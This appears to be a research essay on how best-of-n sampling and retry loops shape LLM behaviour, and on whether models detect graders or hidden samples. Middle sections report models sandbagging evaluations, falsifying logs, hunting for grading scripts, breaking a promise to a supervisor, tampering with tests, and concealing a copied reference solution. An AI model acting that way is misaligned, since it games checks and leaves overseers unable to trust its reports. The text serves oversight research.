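If each call succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n calls is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The derivative with respect to p, n(1 − p)^(n−1), measures how much a small increase in p raises that chance. The factor n reflects the n calls that might benefit, and (1 − p)^(n−1) is the chance that the other n − 1 calls fail, which is the only case where a success in one call matters.

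| Chance of success in one call | Weight at n = 1 | Weight at n = 8 | Weight at n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 7.5 | 23.4 |
| 10% | 1 | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.06 | 0.000000015 |

Raising a prompt's success rate from 1% to 2% raises the chance of at least one success in 32 calls from 27.5% to 47.6%. Raising it from 50% to 51% barely changes that chance, because 32 calls were already nearly certain to include a success. With 32 calls, any prompt with a success rate above about 10.6% gets less weight than it would in ordinary training.

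On a single prompt with right and wrong answers, this weighting doesn't change which answers training favors. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) points out that the gradient for n samples is then the ordinary gradient multiplied by a number that is never negative. The two objectives conflict only because the same model weights are used for many prompts.

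Suppose method A solves 60% of problems, method B solves the other 40%, and the model can't tell which kind of problem it has. With one call per problem, the best policy is to always use A, which succeeds 60% of the time. With 32 calls, always using A still succeeds only 60% of the time, but choosing A or B at random on each call succeeds almost every time. Training for 32 samples therefore pushes the model towards choosing at random. If a program then calls the model only once, the model succeeds 50% of the time instead of 60%.

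When the reward can take a range of values, the best policy can depend on the number of samples even for a single prompt. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) gives an example where each output is a number drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, and training can move only the centre of the curve. The reward is the square of the number up to 1, and zero above that. For a single sample, the best centre is about 0.86, and about 8% of samples exceed 1. With more samples, the best centre moves closer to 1, because an overshoot does no harm if another sample lands just below 1.

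The disk-space agent could learn the same habit. If a reliable checker rejected every plan that deletes personal files during training, and the orchestrator kept whichever remaining plan frees the most space, a bolder agent would do better even if many of its plans failed the check. Training would make the agent less cautious on each call, but the checker would prevent any harm until someone ran the agent on single calls without a checker.

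This training can favour long shots only if they sometimes succeed during training. The weight is greatest when p is zero, but the model learns nothing from a prompt until at least one sample succeeds. If p is 0.01%, a batch of 32 samples contains a success only 0.3% of the time. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on problems it almost never solved, and found that training for larger n made fewer of them solvable than ordinary training did. Walder and Karkhanis report the opposite on difficult tasks where ordinary training had stalled, probably because their model occasionally succeeded on these tasks and training could reinforce those successes.

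### Many samples in training, but no selection

Ordinary reinforcement learning also draws many samples per prompt, so it might seem to teach a model to expect selection. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method, draws a group of outputs for one prompt and compares each output's reward with the group's average. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct answer gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. The training program then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

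Each output gets credit for its own reward, so the objective is the average success rate of a single call, however large the group. Many versions also divide by the group's standard deviation, which gives extra weight to very easy and very hard prompts but doesn't reward the group for its best output.

Walder and Karkhanis assign credit differently, so that the same eight samples train the model for a smaller batch of k. With k = 4 and two correct answers out of eight, each correct answer gets 0.5 and each wrong one gets 0.357. Wrong answers get credit because most batches of four that contain one also contain a correct answer. If five of the eight are correct, every batch of four contains a correct answer, so all eight get 0.5. Training then does not favor the correct answers, whereas GRPO would still make the three wrong ones less likely.

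A model trained for a long time with group sampling won't necessarily behave as if a program will select among its outputs. To predict whether it will, a developer needs to know how the training program assigned credit, not just how many samples it drew.

### Training for the draw or for the win

*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) places best-of-n training in the wider framework of energy-based models. Such a model gives each output a number, its energy, and makes the output's probability proportional to exp(−energy). Best-of-n fits this form because it multiplies each output's probability by n·v^(n−1), where v is again the share of outputs that score lower. Selection therefore adds −(n − 1) log v to the energy, so low-scoring outputs have higher energy and become rarer as n grows. The added term is a smooth function of the output's rank, so training can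 differentiate it.

The framework also separates two training aims. Best-of-n distillation trains a model so that a single output resembles the winner of n earlier ones, and the model behaves as if selection had already happened. In the training that Chow and colleagues introduced, the program still draws n outputs in use, so the model learns to supply good candidates and behaves as if selection were still to come. Dai and Du repeat the claim that a model trained this way learns to mix its best responses with more diverse ones, but they add no new experiment.

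Distillation can be dangerous when the score is wrong. An agent perfectly distilled from best-of-50 in the original disk-space example would write an excessive plan in 63.6% of single calls, instead of 2%. If the orchestrator kept drawing fifty plans, the result would match best-of-2,500 from the original agent, and an excessive plan would be practically certain to win. If the agent were instead trained only on plans that met the target, about two thirds of single calls would produce an excessive plan, the same share as with blind retries.

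Researchers have since also questioned whether all n outputs should come from the same policy. If a policy spreads its probability evenly over five approaches, five independent samples cover all five only 3.84% of the time. Mahajan, Zhang and Pacchiano (2026), in *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives*, therefore trained five adapters (small sets of extra weights attached to a shared model) and drew one answer from each. They rewarded the group of answers if at least one was correct.

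On Sudoku puzzles, using five adapters raised the share with at least one correct answer in five from 74.2% to 80.3%. Making a single adapter five times larger left it at 74.2%. Only 6.0% of the puzzles were solved by all five adapters, while 44.0% were solved by exactly one, so the adapters had specialised. A candidate from such a system has a role in the batch that its prompt doesn't mention. The proof that an output carries no evidence of n assumes the same model for every n, so it wouldn't apply if a developer used these adapters only for batches of five.

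### Training with several attempts

Training can also prepare a model for retries. In *Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Du and Fu (2025) gave a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model a random number of attempts, from one to five, at each mathematics problem, and included that number in the prompt. After a wrong answer, the model received a message that the answer was wrong, with the number of attempts left. A correct answer earned the same reward on any attempt, with no penalty for earlier failures.

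A model trained on multiple attempts averaged 45.6% accuracy on five mathematics tests with one attempt, 52.5% with two and 53.8% with four. A model trained on single attempts rose only from 42.3% to 43.2% with a second attempt. Since both models got the same feedback in the test, this suggests that the first model learned how to use the feedback during training.

Chung and colleagues expect a model to explore more freely when it has many attempts left and to answer carefully when it has only one, but they didn't measure this. One could test it by changing only the number of attempts stated in the first prompt and checking whether the first answer gets worse or more varied as that number rises. With a single attempt each, their model did slightly better overall than the other one, but it was behind on two of the five tests and level on a third, so that advantage is uncertain.

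The prompt here includes the number of attempts, so the model only needs to learn how to respond to it. If training had left the number out, the model could have learned only one way of making a first attempt, suited to the average of one to five attempts.

### Learning about loops from text

Selection can affect the weights through training text as well as through rewards. This text includes research papers, software documentation and code, some of which describe programs that sample, rank and retry. A model might learn from them that such programs often draw many candidates for programming tasks, and apply this to a prompt that doesn't mention sampling.

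A model that learned from training to expect selection, and did so without any sign of it in the prompt, would be doing out-of-context reasoning, which means using facts from training that the prompt doesn't contain or directly refer to. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) tested for this kind of reasoning by fine-tuning models on descriptions of invented chatbots, such as one called Pangolin that answers in German. The training text contained no examples of Pangolin's answers. They then named Pangolin in a prompt, asked a question in English, and checked whether the model replied in German.

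Repeating a single description hundreds of times had little effect. With 300 different paraphrases of each description, the largest GPT-3 model performed the right task 17% of the time across seven chatbots, compared with about 2% before fine-tuning. A harder test named only the company that made the chatbot, so the model had to combine two facts from separate documents, and the best score was 9%. Accuracy in the main test improved with model size, and all of these models are far weaker than current ones.

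A model applying what it has read about loops would face something like the harder test. It would have to connect a general fact, for example that programs often draw fifty solutions to a programming problem, with the fact that it is writing a solution now. Berglund and colleagues call the second kind of fact self-locating knowledge. Their example is Brad Pitt with amnesia, who reads that Brad Pitt needs a daily medicine but doesn't look for it until he suspects that he is Brad Pitt. They didn't test text about sampling loops, so their results show only that the general mechanism exists.

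Even an accurate text could mislead a model. If a document reports that 10% of requests use fifty samples, those requests account for 84.7% of calls, as in the earlier example. A model that took 10% as the chance that its own call was one of fifty would be badly calibrated across its calls. Documents also describe practice at the time they were written, which may have changed by the time a program calls the model.

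### Does this count as inference?

A model trained for 32 samples writes as if 32 will be drawn, even when only one is, and the resulting loss in performance is measurable. Walder and Karkhanis trained models for batches of one, two, four and eight samples, then tested them on mathematics problems at the same batch sizes. At each size, the model trained for it did best. Barakat and colleagues trained a small Qwen model for batches of eight in five separate runs and compared the results with the model before this training.

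| Model | Training | At least one correct in one call | At least one correct in eight calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B (Walder and Karkhanis) | For one sample | 22.2% | 37.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B (Walder and Karkhanis) | For eight samples | 20.7% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Walder and Karkhanis) | For one sample | 51.2% | 55.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Walder and Karkhanis) | For eight samples | 48.6% | 59.0% |
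| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B (Barakat and colleagues) | Before this training | 70.1% | 83.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B (Barakat and colleagues) | For eight samples | 67.7% | 85.5% |

Barakat and colleagues attribute the loss to interference between prompts. Training for eight samples gives most weight to the hard prompts, and changes that help with these can make the model worse at the others. In their runs, the gradient for eight samples soon pointed partly against the gradient for one sample.

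Training for many samples doesn't always reduce single-sample accuracy. When Chow and colleagues trained Gemma 2B for 32 samples, its accuracy with a single sample rose from 22% to 26%. That model started from a much lower level, so it may have had more to learn that was useful in both settings. Walder and Karkhanis also improved both measures by starting with a large batch size and reducing it during training. The selector matters too. Chow and colleagues got their best results with a learned selector when they used the same selector in training.

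Training can also fit a model to uncertainty about n. In the earlier example, method A solves 60% of problems and the other method solves 40%. If half of the training requests use one call and half use 32, the policy with the highest average success uses method A about 87% of the time. It succeeds on 57.5% of single calls, close to the maximum of 60%, and on 99.5% of batches of 32. A careful reasoner who knew how often each value of n occurs would choose the same policy. The model may reach it without representing n, because training has already done the equivalent calculation.

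This is closer to inference when the model's behaviour depends on the prompt. If training used batches of 32 for programming problems and single calls for letters, a model could learn to take risks with programming problems and be careful with letters. Its behaviour would then depend on the kind of task, which is evidence of how many samples are being drawn. It would still be wrong whenever a developer wanted only one solution to a programming problem, unless it could also respond to a statement that this was the only call.

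A last experiment by Berglund and colleagues suggests how a model can come to repeat a behaviour out of habit after its knowledge helped it find that behaviour. They used reinforcement learning to train a small Llama model to write film reviews, with up to one point for a positive tone and ten for writing in German. The prompt didn't mention German. Models already trained on text about the German-speaking chatbot Pangolin discovered the larger reward, and were writing in German 88% of the time after 500 training steps. Models without that earlier training never discovered it. After the reinforcement learning, the first group tended to answer in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot, so the behaviour no longer depended on what they had learned about Pangolin. A model could similarly learn to give risky answers that make sense only if it is being sampled many times, and keep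 giving them when the prompt states that there will be only one sample.

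## Do current models notice graders and loops they were not told about?

Suppose the disk-space agent's prompt asks only for a deletion plan. The agent might still guess that a script will measure the plan, that other calls are writing rival plans, or that the program will ask again if the plan frees too little space. Researchers have good evidence that models guess that a grader exists. They call it *grader awareness* when a model represents, in words or only internally, that something will score its output. They have far less evidence on whether models guess that there are rival plans or retries, because studies of graders haven't measured this.

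### Reasoning about graders in o3

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026), OpenAI uses *metagaming* to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario in the prompt. In tabletop games, a player metagames by using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. A model's reasoning can count as metagaming even if its guess about the oversight is wrong or it never decides whether it is in training, in a test or in ordinary use. Using information about the scoring doesn't count if the prompt contains all the information available. The disk-space agent would be metagaming if it wondered, unprompted, whether a script would add up its gigabytes, but not if it responded to a retry note that gave the total.

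OpenAI studied checkpoints of its reasoning model o3, which are copies saved during training, in this case during reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities and before any safety training. The researchers ran the checkpoints on hard engineering tasks and on alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception. OpenAI had used the alignment tests in earlier work with Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A monitor then searched the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for metagaming.

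During this training, which included no alignment tests, the share of alignment-test samples in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The share stayed at zero on the engineering tasks, so the model wasn't calling every task an alignment test. Metagaming in the broader sense rose on both kinds of task.

Some of the guesses were specific. Faced with an impossible coding task, the model raised the possibility that hidden tests would run after it submitted its work and catch its workaround. In a scenario where it could falsify logs, it guessed that a language model would score how believable its reply was. It also acted on such guesses by searching its working environment for a grader that it assumed was there. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that both early and late checkpoints did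 this. In tests designed to reveal interest in graders, the checkpoints opened a grading script or ran similar searches in up to a third of samples.

Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because in the log scenario metagaming became more common while the amount of reasoning stayed roughly constant. Incentives did matter in another test, which used two prompts that disclosed the evaluation equally. In one, a high score would block the model's deployment, and in the other, a low score would. Reasoning about the evaluation increased over training only when a high score would block deployment.

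When OpenAI asked the model afterwards whether a conversation was real or a test, later checkpoints were not significantly better at telling which it was. Training may therefore have made o3 mention being tested more often without making it better at recognising tests. The 20.6% figure measures how often o3 wrote about being in an alignment test, which is a poor guide to how often it could have recognised one.

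It also isn't always clear where a scenario ends. In one of OpenAI's example transcripts, taken from a public dataset, the model has to say whether some text is "part of a process by which developers oversee your behavior". Answering requires thinking about oversight, so it is hard to say which of the model's thoughts lie outside the scenario. The boundary depends on what whoever wrote the prompt intended, and the model has only the prompt. This makes the absolute rates uncertain, but it affects the rise over training less, since the tests stayed the same.

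### From the checkpoint to real use

Later training changed metagaming very unevenly across tasks. Between the last of these checkpoints and the released o3, metagaming fell slightly on the impossible coding task, from 62.1% to 58.3% of samples. On the questions where a high score would block deployment, it rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions, mainly deliberate underperformance, rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. In the log scenario, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%.

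The large fall in the log scenario may have happened because the model learned to be honest for its own sake, or because it learned not to write down its thoughts about the grader. OpenAI was still developing ways to tell which.

In real use, written metagaming is rare. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of recent internal conversations with Codex, its coding agent, and in about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's turns. The two rates come from different models and use different units, so they don't show that ChatGPT does it more often. The model didn't show awareness of its actual environment in any of the confirmed cases.

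A monitor flagged each of these cases before a person confirmed it, so the rates exclude cases the monitor missed and anything the model noticed but didn't write down. They also don't show how often a model failed to notice a grader, since most of those conversations may not have had one.

### Signs of a grader in activations

Models can take account of a grader without mentioning it, so Anthropic also looks at activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are one model with different safeguards, describes a study of the coding tasks in the model's training. The study used another version of the model, and Anthropic warns that results for the final version could differ significantly.

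The researchers mainly used a natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into short descriptions in words. For each transcript, they picked 50 random tokens that the model had written and generated a description of the activations at each one. They had these descriptions checked for signs of grader awareness. A Claude model then read any suspicious ones alongside the transcript and a task summary, and decided whether the model being studied had been aware of a grader without writing so. It also separated *nominal* awareness, a passive belief that a grader exists, from *exploitative* awareness, where the model considers how the grader will interpret its actions.

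Anthropic had already sorted the tasks by the risk of grader hacking, in which the model earns more reward by exploiting a second model that grades its work. Nominal and exploitative awareness were both considerably more common in the high-risk tasks, and exploitative awareness occurred almost only there. Both became more common during training, mainly in the high-risk tasks, and nominal awareness increased more. A monitor that read only the chain of thought flagged far fewer episodes.

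In one transcript from the final model, a coding agent found the finished reference solution in the project's version history. Nothing in the task forbade using it. In its visible reasoning, the agent justified a choice it had copied from the solution as ordinary engineering, and it didn't mention the solution in its final report. The descriptions of its activations mentioned that the reasoning had to look like good practice and not like an attempt to match the grader.

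Such descriptions can be wrong, as Anthropic acknowledges, so the researchers added another measure. They recorded the model's activations on "The Assistant is writing code:" and on longer versions stating, for example, that a language model would grade the code's style. Subtracting the activations on the short version from those on each longer one gives a direction in activation space. Within the high-risk tasks, transcripts that the first method had marked as grader-aware also had activations further along these directions. A third method, which looks for individual features inside the network, failed to measure grader awareness. The agreement between the first two methods is reassuring, though both might respond to text that merely resembles a graded task.

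Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model, was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. This rate is much higher than OpenAI's rates for real use, but it comes from training, where there usually is a grader.

### What changed when Anthropic suppressed it

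Anthropic tested whether these representations affect behaviour by altering the model's activations to weaken the representations in a sample of the high-risk tasks. The model then less often flagged minor decisions as judgement calls, advertised its own good conduct, or announced that it had followed the user's instructions. Its reward for behaviour also fell, and it fell most when the researchers used the direction that most specifically described exploiting a model acting as judge.

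The model mostly changed how it presented its work. The researchers saw little change in how it approached the coding, although they didn't measure this. The model had therefore learned from its awareness of a grader, at least in part, to write things that graders would score well.

Anthropic found little grader awareness in transcripts of its staff using the model for coding. The researchers then made some training prompts look more like real use by rewriting the user's message and adding parts of the software that runs the model in practice. This reduced the showy habits and the reward, but reduced grader awareness only modestly. Other features of the training prompts must therefore also trigger the habits.

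The disk-space agent would probably represent a grader if its prompt resembled a training task, whether or not the orchestrator scored anything. If the prompt looked like a casual user request, the agent might not represent a grader, even while a program ranked fifty of its plans.

### Giving models opposite beliefs

A model may mention a grader and then ignore it, so counting these mentions doesn't show how much graders influence its choices. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI instead changed what models believed about graders and measured whether the models' behaviour changed to match. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it represents a grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

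Using a prompt to give a model such a belief works poorly, because a capable model may disbelieve it or suspect a test. The researchers instead fine-tuned models on synthetic documents, which were invented memos, articles and papers written as if some claim were true. The documents described what graders and other parties preferred, but never how AI models behaved, so that a model couldn't just imitate an example.

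Suppose a model learns from these documents that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the Python language, and starts writing them. It may be trying to satisfy the grader, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions too. The researchers therefore gave each copy of the model two conflicting claims. One copy learned that graders prefer comprehensions and users prefer ordinary loops, and another learned the reverse. If R is the share of a copy's solutions that use comprehensions, then

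grader gap = R(grader for, users against) − R(grader against, users for).

A positive gap means the model sided with the grader. The researchers measured these gaps on three harmless coding-style choices, setting the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. The gaps in favour of the grader, averaged over 14 coding tests, grew between early and late checkpoints of o3's capability training. Gaps between pairs of other authorities changed much less.

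They also tested a choice with more at stake, in which an agent had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool and then needed that tool to finish its task. In one condition, the documents claimed that graders reward finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, the documents reversed these preferences.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when graders reward completion | Broke the promise when graders reward honesty | Ratio of the odds |
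|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

Before the fine-tuning, the late checkpoint broke this promise about as often as it did in the 87% condition. Most of the effect therefore came from the belief that graders reward honesty, which made the model keep its word even though it had also learned that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished.

To check the method, the researchers applied it to models with known aims. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models to pass coding tests by tampering with the tests. On short Python tasks, the average grader gap for comprehensions was 86 percentage points in one model, compared with 33 in the model it started from, and 15 points in the other, compared with 2. Højmark and colleagues also trained three models to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified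 whom each model had been trained to please, but on three of four tests the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader.

The o3 results come from a single training run before safety training, so they don't show how far the released model would follow a grader. Most of the tasks were short, and fine-tuning may have changed more than the intended beliefs. Even so, the difference between 87% and 9% is hard to explain unless the late checkpoint was using what it had learned about graders.

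### Flexible pursuit or trained habit?

A model can respond to graders by working out what a particular grader rewards, or by repeating whatever earned reward in training. These lead to different behavior when circumstances change. Suppose an agent earned reward in training whenever it ran a command to empty a certain temporary folder. On a computer without that folder, an agent pursuing reward would stop using the command, while an agent acting from habit would keep trying it.

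Much of the behavior people see in everyday use looks like habit. A model may agree that its stock phrases annoy the user and then keep using them, which suggests it isn't using them to win approval. The showy remarks in Anthropic's study may also be habit, since they became rarer when the prompts looked more like real use, while grader awareness fell only modestly.

Cheating learned in training can also stay mostly limited to similar tasks. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating. Its rate of cheating rose from 3% to 38% on one set of new programming tasks, but only slightly on two other tests. One of those two tests is weak evidence that the habit is narrow, because the model already cheated on it often before this training.

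Habit can't easily explain the results on opposite beliefs. The two copies of the late o3 checkpoint had the same history of rewards, and therefore the same fixed habits, yet they behaved very differently after reading different documents about graders. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a summary of the study by Højmark and colleagues, also describes a late checkpoint that adapted to a grader it had just encountered. When a user asked for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained a stray block of data about a grader that rewarded even numbers, the model answered 4.

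Both accounts may be right about different situations. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of input, and suggest that a model might rely on simple rules for pleasing users in chat but reason about graders in tasks that resemble its training. This would help explain why some people rarely see a model cheat at ordinary work, while others regularly see cheating on long tasks they leave running.

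It also suggests a risk for people who build loops. An orchestrator that reports a score and repeats the request until the score is high enough makes ordinary work look like training. If this triggers reward-seeking, the disk-space agent might be more likely to exceed its instructions when a program reports how many gigabytes it freed than when a user asks for the same cleanup in conversation. An experiment could test this by giving the agent the same task and target in both forms.

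### A grader is not a count

A model can correctly guess that something will grade its output without guessing n, because a program can grade one output or fifty. In the examples from o3, the model speculated about hidden tests, a scoring model and its own reward, all of which could apply to a single output. It also used unusual words for oversight, including "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator". OpenAI reports only that such words increasingly referred to oversight and feedback from outside the scenario, so "aggregator" does not necessarily mean a program that combines many outputs.

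Anthropic's measurements also couldn't reliably distinguish a model that expected to be graded alone from one that expected to be one of fifty candidates. The sentences that defined its grader directions mention training, grading, correctness, style and a judge, but not other samples or further attempts.

A guess about a grader can still be indirect evidence of n, because training usually draws several samples per prompt. Suppose a model thinks it has a 30% chance of being in such a training run, and that 10% of its calls outside such runs have *siblings*, meaning other calls with the same prompt for the same request. Its probability of having siblings should then be 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 37%. If new evidence made it 90% sure that it was in such a run, that probability would rise to 91%. The siblings may not be competing, though, because many training methods reward each output for its own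 score.

Expecting a test is also different from expecting another attempt. After a failed test, a program might retry, report an error or carry on, and the hidden tests that o3 imagined don't indicate which of these would happen.

Models respond to repeated failures they can see. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, describes tests where the model repeatedly failed at a task. Internal representations of desperation grew stronger with each failure, then weakened once the model cheated. This pattern could not build up over blind retries, because the model does not see its earlier attempts.

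### A direct test

No published experiment seems to have asked a model how many candidates a program drew, or what would trigger a retry, and then scored its answers. The closest experiments test whether models can judge their own temperature or detect text inserted into their turns. An experimenter could test this directly with the disk-space task by varying three things separately.

| What varies | What stays fixed | What the best answer depends on |
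|---|---|---|
| Siblings: one call or fifty | The whole prompt and the settings | Only how common batches are |
| Retry notes: present or absent | The task and the rest of the prompt | How often notes appear in looped and single calls |
| History: single draws or best-of-16 winners | The task, the number of turns and the formatting | How the past plans rank among those the model would usually write |

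To test whether a model notices hidden siblings, the experimenter would run equal numbers of single-call requests and batches of fifty. Once the plans are complete, the experimenter would pick one call at random from each request and ask the model, as a follow-up in that call, for the probability that the call had siblings. Each request leads to exactly one question, so the right answer is 50% under every way of counting calls discussed earlier, and the question can include this figure.

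The score would be the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the truth, so lower is better. Always answering 50% scores log 2, or 0.69 nats, per question. No model can do better on average, given the proof that a call's output carries no evidence of n. If one did, the orchestrator would be leaking information, perhaps through different wording in large batches. The call must be chosen at random, because if only winning plans got the question, an unusually large plan would be evidence of selection.

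For retry notes, the experimenter could tell the model the rates from the earlier example, in which 10% of calls are looped and a note appears in 60% of looped calls and 1% of single calls. A model that ignores the notes and always gives a 10% probability of being in a loop has an average log loss of 0.325 nats per call. A model that gives 87% when there is a note and 4.3% when there isn't has an average loss of 0.192 nats, the lowest possible.

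Next, the experimenter would put the note in 5% of single calls, which lowers the best answer after a note to 57%. This would expose a model that treats any note as near-proof of a loop. If the model answered 99% after every note and gave the best answer otherwise, it would lose 0.371 nats per call, more than if it had ignored the notes. The experimenter could also test whether the model knows the retry rule by asking it to assign probabilities to several possible rules, such as retrying after any error, retrying below 20 gigabytes, or never retrying.

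In the test for selected history, every past plan would come from the model itself, either as a single draw or as the largest of sixteen. An outside program would resample the earlier prompts to calculate how much evidence of selection the history contains. Four turns could provide up to 7.3 nats on average when the plans were selected, so a large gap between the program's score and the model's would show that the model had missed much of the evidence. The experimenter should also include unselected histories that happened to go well, because otherwise a model could score well by treating success as a sign of selection.

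Anthropic has already asked Claude for probabilities when testing whether it recognises evaluations. Claude rated how likely a transcript was to be artificial, from 0 to 1, and Anthropic averaged three answers. These ratings correlated only weakly with the signs of awareness in Claude's activations, so an experimenter should also record activations and chains of thought. Records from before the follow-up question are particularly useful, since the question itself could make the model think about sampling for the first time.

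The method of opposite beliefs could show whether a belief about n affects behaviour, without asking the model anything. One copy of the disk-space agent would learn from synthetic documents that cleanup programs usually draw fifty plans, discard the unsafe ones and carry out the largest remaining one. Another copy would learn that they draw one plan and carry it out unchecked. If the first copy wrote riskier plans, the cause might not be the number of plans, because the promise of a safety check could encourage risk on its own. The experimenter would therefore also need a third copy, trained on documents about a single plan that gets a safety check.

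## What should a model do if it cannot tell how often it is sampled?

A model may be unable to tell whether an orchestrator is sampling one plan from it or fifty. In either case, a plan has an effect only if the orchestrator carries it out, so the model should write each plan as if it will be used.

In the disk-space example, a given excessive plan in a batch of fifty has a 63.6% chance of being carried out. A given modest plan is carried out only if the other 49 are modest too and it ranks first, which happens 0.98^49/50 = 0.7% of the time on average. The excessive plan is about 86 times as likely to be carried out. A rare lapse therefore matters even if the model is careful in 98% of calls, because the lapse is the output most likely to be used.

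### Three curses

Economists know this kind of reasoning from auctions. *The Swing Voter's Curse* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1995) describes bidders for an oil lease who each have a private estimate of its value. If they all bid their estimates, the winner pays too much, because winning means that every other estimate was lower. Bidders can avoid this "winner's curse" by asking what must be true if their own bid is the highest, and bidding less than their estimate alone would suggest.

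The disk-space agent could make the same mistake with a folder of old videos. Suppose the folder is equally likely to be a spare copy or the only copy, and each call classifies it correctly 95% of the time. A call lists the folder for deletion when it classifies the folder as a spare, and any plan that lists it frees more space than any plan that doesn't. If the agent makes only one call and the plan lists the folder, the folder is a spare 95% of the time.

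With fifty calls, a plan that lists the folder is almost certain to win if the folder is a spare. If the folder is the only copy, such a plan still wins 92.3% of the time, because at least one of the fifty calls will probably misjudge it. A winning plan that lists the folder is therefore right only 1/(1 + 0.923) = 52% of the time, so an agent that assumes its plan will win should lower its confidence from 95% to 52%. This applies only if the calls make mistakes independently. If a misleading file name fools either all fifty calls or none, winning is no evidence of a mistake and 95% is still correct.

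Feddersen and Pesendorfer apply the same reasoning to elections. In their example, everyone prefers a proposed alternative to the status quo if its cost is low, and the status quo if its cost is high. At least one voter knows the cost, and the rest think there is a 90% chance that it is high. If all the uninformed voters choose the status quo, one of them can change the result only when informed voters have chosen the alternative, which they do only if the cost is low. That voter should therefore vote for the alternative, despite being 90% sure that it is worse. But if all the uninformed voters did this, each would do better by switching back. Here, the uninformed voters do best to abstain and let the informed voters decide. *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory* (2009) reports that voters in an experiment adjusted their behaviour as if they understood this reasoning, though not fully.

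The agent's reasoning about the videos can become circular in the same way. If the other 49 calls all leave the folder out as a precaution, a plan that lists it will win whether or not the folder is a spare. Winning is then no evidence of a mistake, so the agent's confidence returns to 95% and listing the folder looks reasonable again. The agent could abstain by leaving the folder out and mentioning it to the user. But the other candidates have no more information than this one, so abstaining helps only if someone who can answer the question sees it.

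The third curse, the optimizer's curse, affects whoever does the choosing. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that if someone estimates the value of several options and picks the highest, the chosen option will on average be worth less than its estimate. This happens even if every estimate is right on average, because an error that raises an option's estimate also makes that option more likely to be picked. Their 2007 correction to the paper gives an average shortfall of 0.85 for three equally good options when the errors have a standard deviation of 1, and 0.54 if the true values are 1 apart. With fifty equally good options and errors that follow a bell curve, the shortfall would be about 2.25.

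The disk-space selector counts gigabytes correctly, but gigabytes are only a rough estimate of how useful a plan is, so it tends to pick a plan whose gigabyte count most overstates its usefulness. Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction, which in simple cases moves each estimate towards the average by an amount that depends on how noisy the estimates are. If all the estimates are equally noisy, the ranking stays the same, but the correction can still help the orchestrator decide whether the winner is good enough to use.

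### One policy for every call

The agent can avoid the circularity by choosing one rule for all its calls, since they share a policy. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) explore this with an absent-minded driver in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*. The driver has to leave a motorway at the second exit to get home, which is worth 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and driving past both leads to a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and the driver can't remember whether he has already passed one.

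A driver who always exits gets 0, and one who never exits gets 1. If the driver continues with probability p at each exit, the expected payoff is 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p², which reaches its maximum of 4/3 at p = 2/3. Random choice helps because any fixed rule makes the driver do the same thing at both exits.

A driver who planned never to exit may reconsider on the road. At an intersection, the driver thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second, so exiting now seems to be worth 2, the average of 0 and 4. That is better than the planned 1, so the driver wants to change the plan despite having learned nothing unexpected. If random choices are allowed, the only plan the driver would not want to change on the road is to exit with probability 5/9, which yields about 1.19 on average, compared with 1.33 for the best plan made in advance.

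Piccione and Rubinstein have no firm view on how to resolve the paradox, but they call commitment to the best advance plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior". In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry reply that planning and acting involve different considerations but don't conflict. If the driver, once on the road, treats the choice at the other intersection as fixed at the planned odds, exiting and continuing are both worth 1.6, so there is no reason to abandon the plan.

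A blind retry loop closely resembles the driver's trip, because both calls have the same prompt and the second happens only if the first plan fails. A parallel batch better fits an older interpretation that Piccione and Rubinstein attribute to Isbell, in which the decision maker is an organisation that gives the same simple instructions to many agents with the same interests.

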